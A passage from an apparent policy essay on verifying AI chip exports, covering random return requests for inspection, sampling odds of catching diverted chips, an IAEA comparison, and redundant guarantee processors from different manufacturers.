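Physical checks don't depend on the driver. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which an owner must send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. An inspector there can check the chip's labels, look for tampering and request an attestation. A copied key in another machine would not help the owner pass this inspection, but a chip hidden in a neighbouring country might arrive in time.

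If an owner has diverted 5% of their chips, 60 requests for randomly chosen chips have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip, almost regardless of fleet size. Avellar and Grunewald expect the extra work to be a small fraction of normal replacements, which ran at about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs. That holds for an owner of 100,000 chips, who would replace about 450 a year anyway. For an owner of 10,000, who would replace about 45, 60 requests would more than double the number of swaps.

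An inspector can sample only the chips they know about. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It then began to use much broader information about each country. A chip inspector would similarly need sales records and some way of finding undeclared data centres.

### Tolerating some broken chips

A rule can still work if one chip is compromised. If an inspector is confident that an owner has compromised at most 2% of 10,000 chips, the rule can allow for up to 200 chips of hidden capacity by setting the permitted total slightly lower. Petrie and Aarne take a similar view of seals, which a skilled attacker may defeat on one device but would struggle to defeat across much of a data centre unnoticed.

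This margin is useful only if chips are compromised independently. An exploit for shared firmware can raise the compromised share from zero to 100% in an afternoon, and the inspector's sample from the previous week would still show no compromised chips.

Using different components reduces that risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision. If each had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two were would be 2.8%. But all three would run the same instructions, so the vote protects against a manufacturer's hidden backdoor but not against a mistake in the shared program. Protecting against software flaws too would require separate teams to write separate programs, and even those teams might misread an ambiguous rule in the same way.
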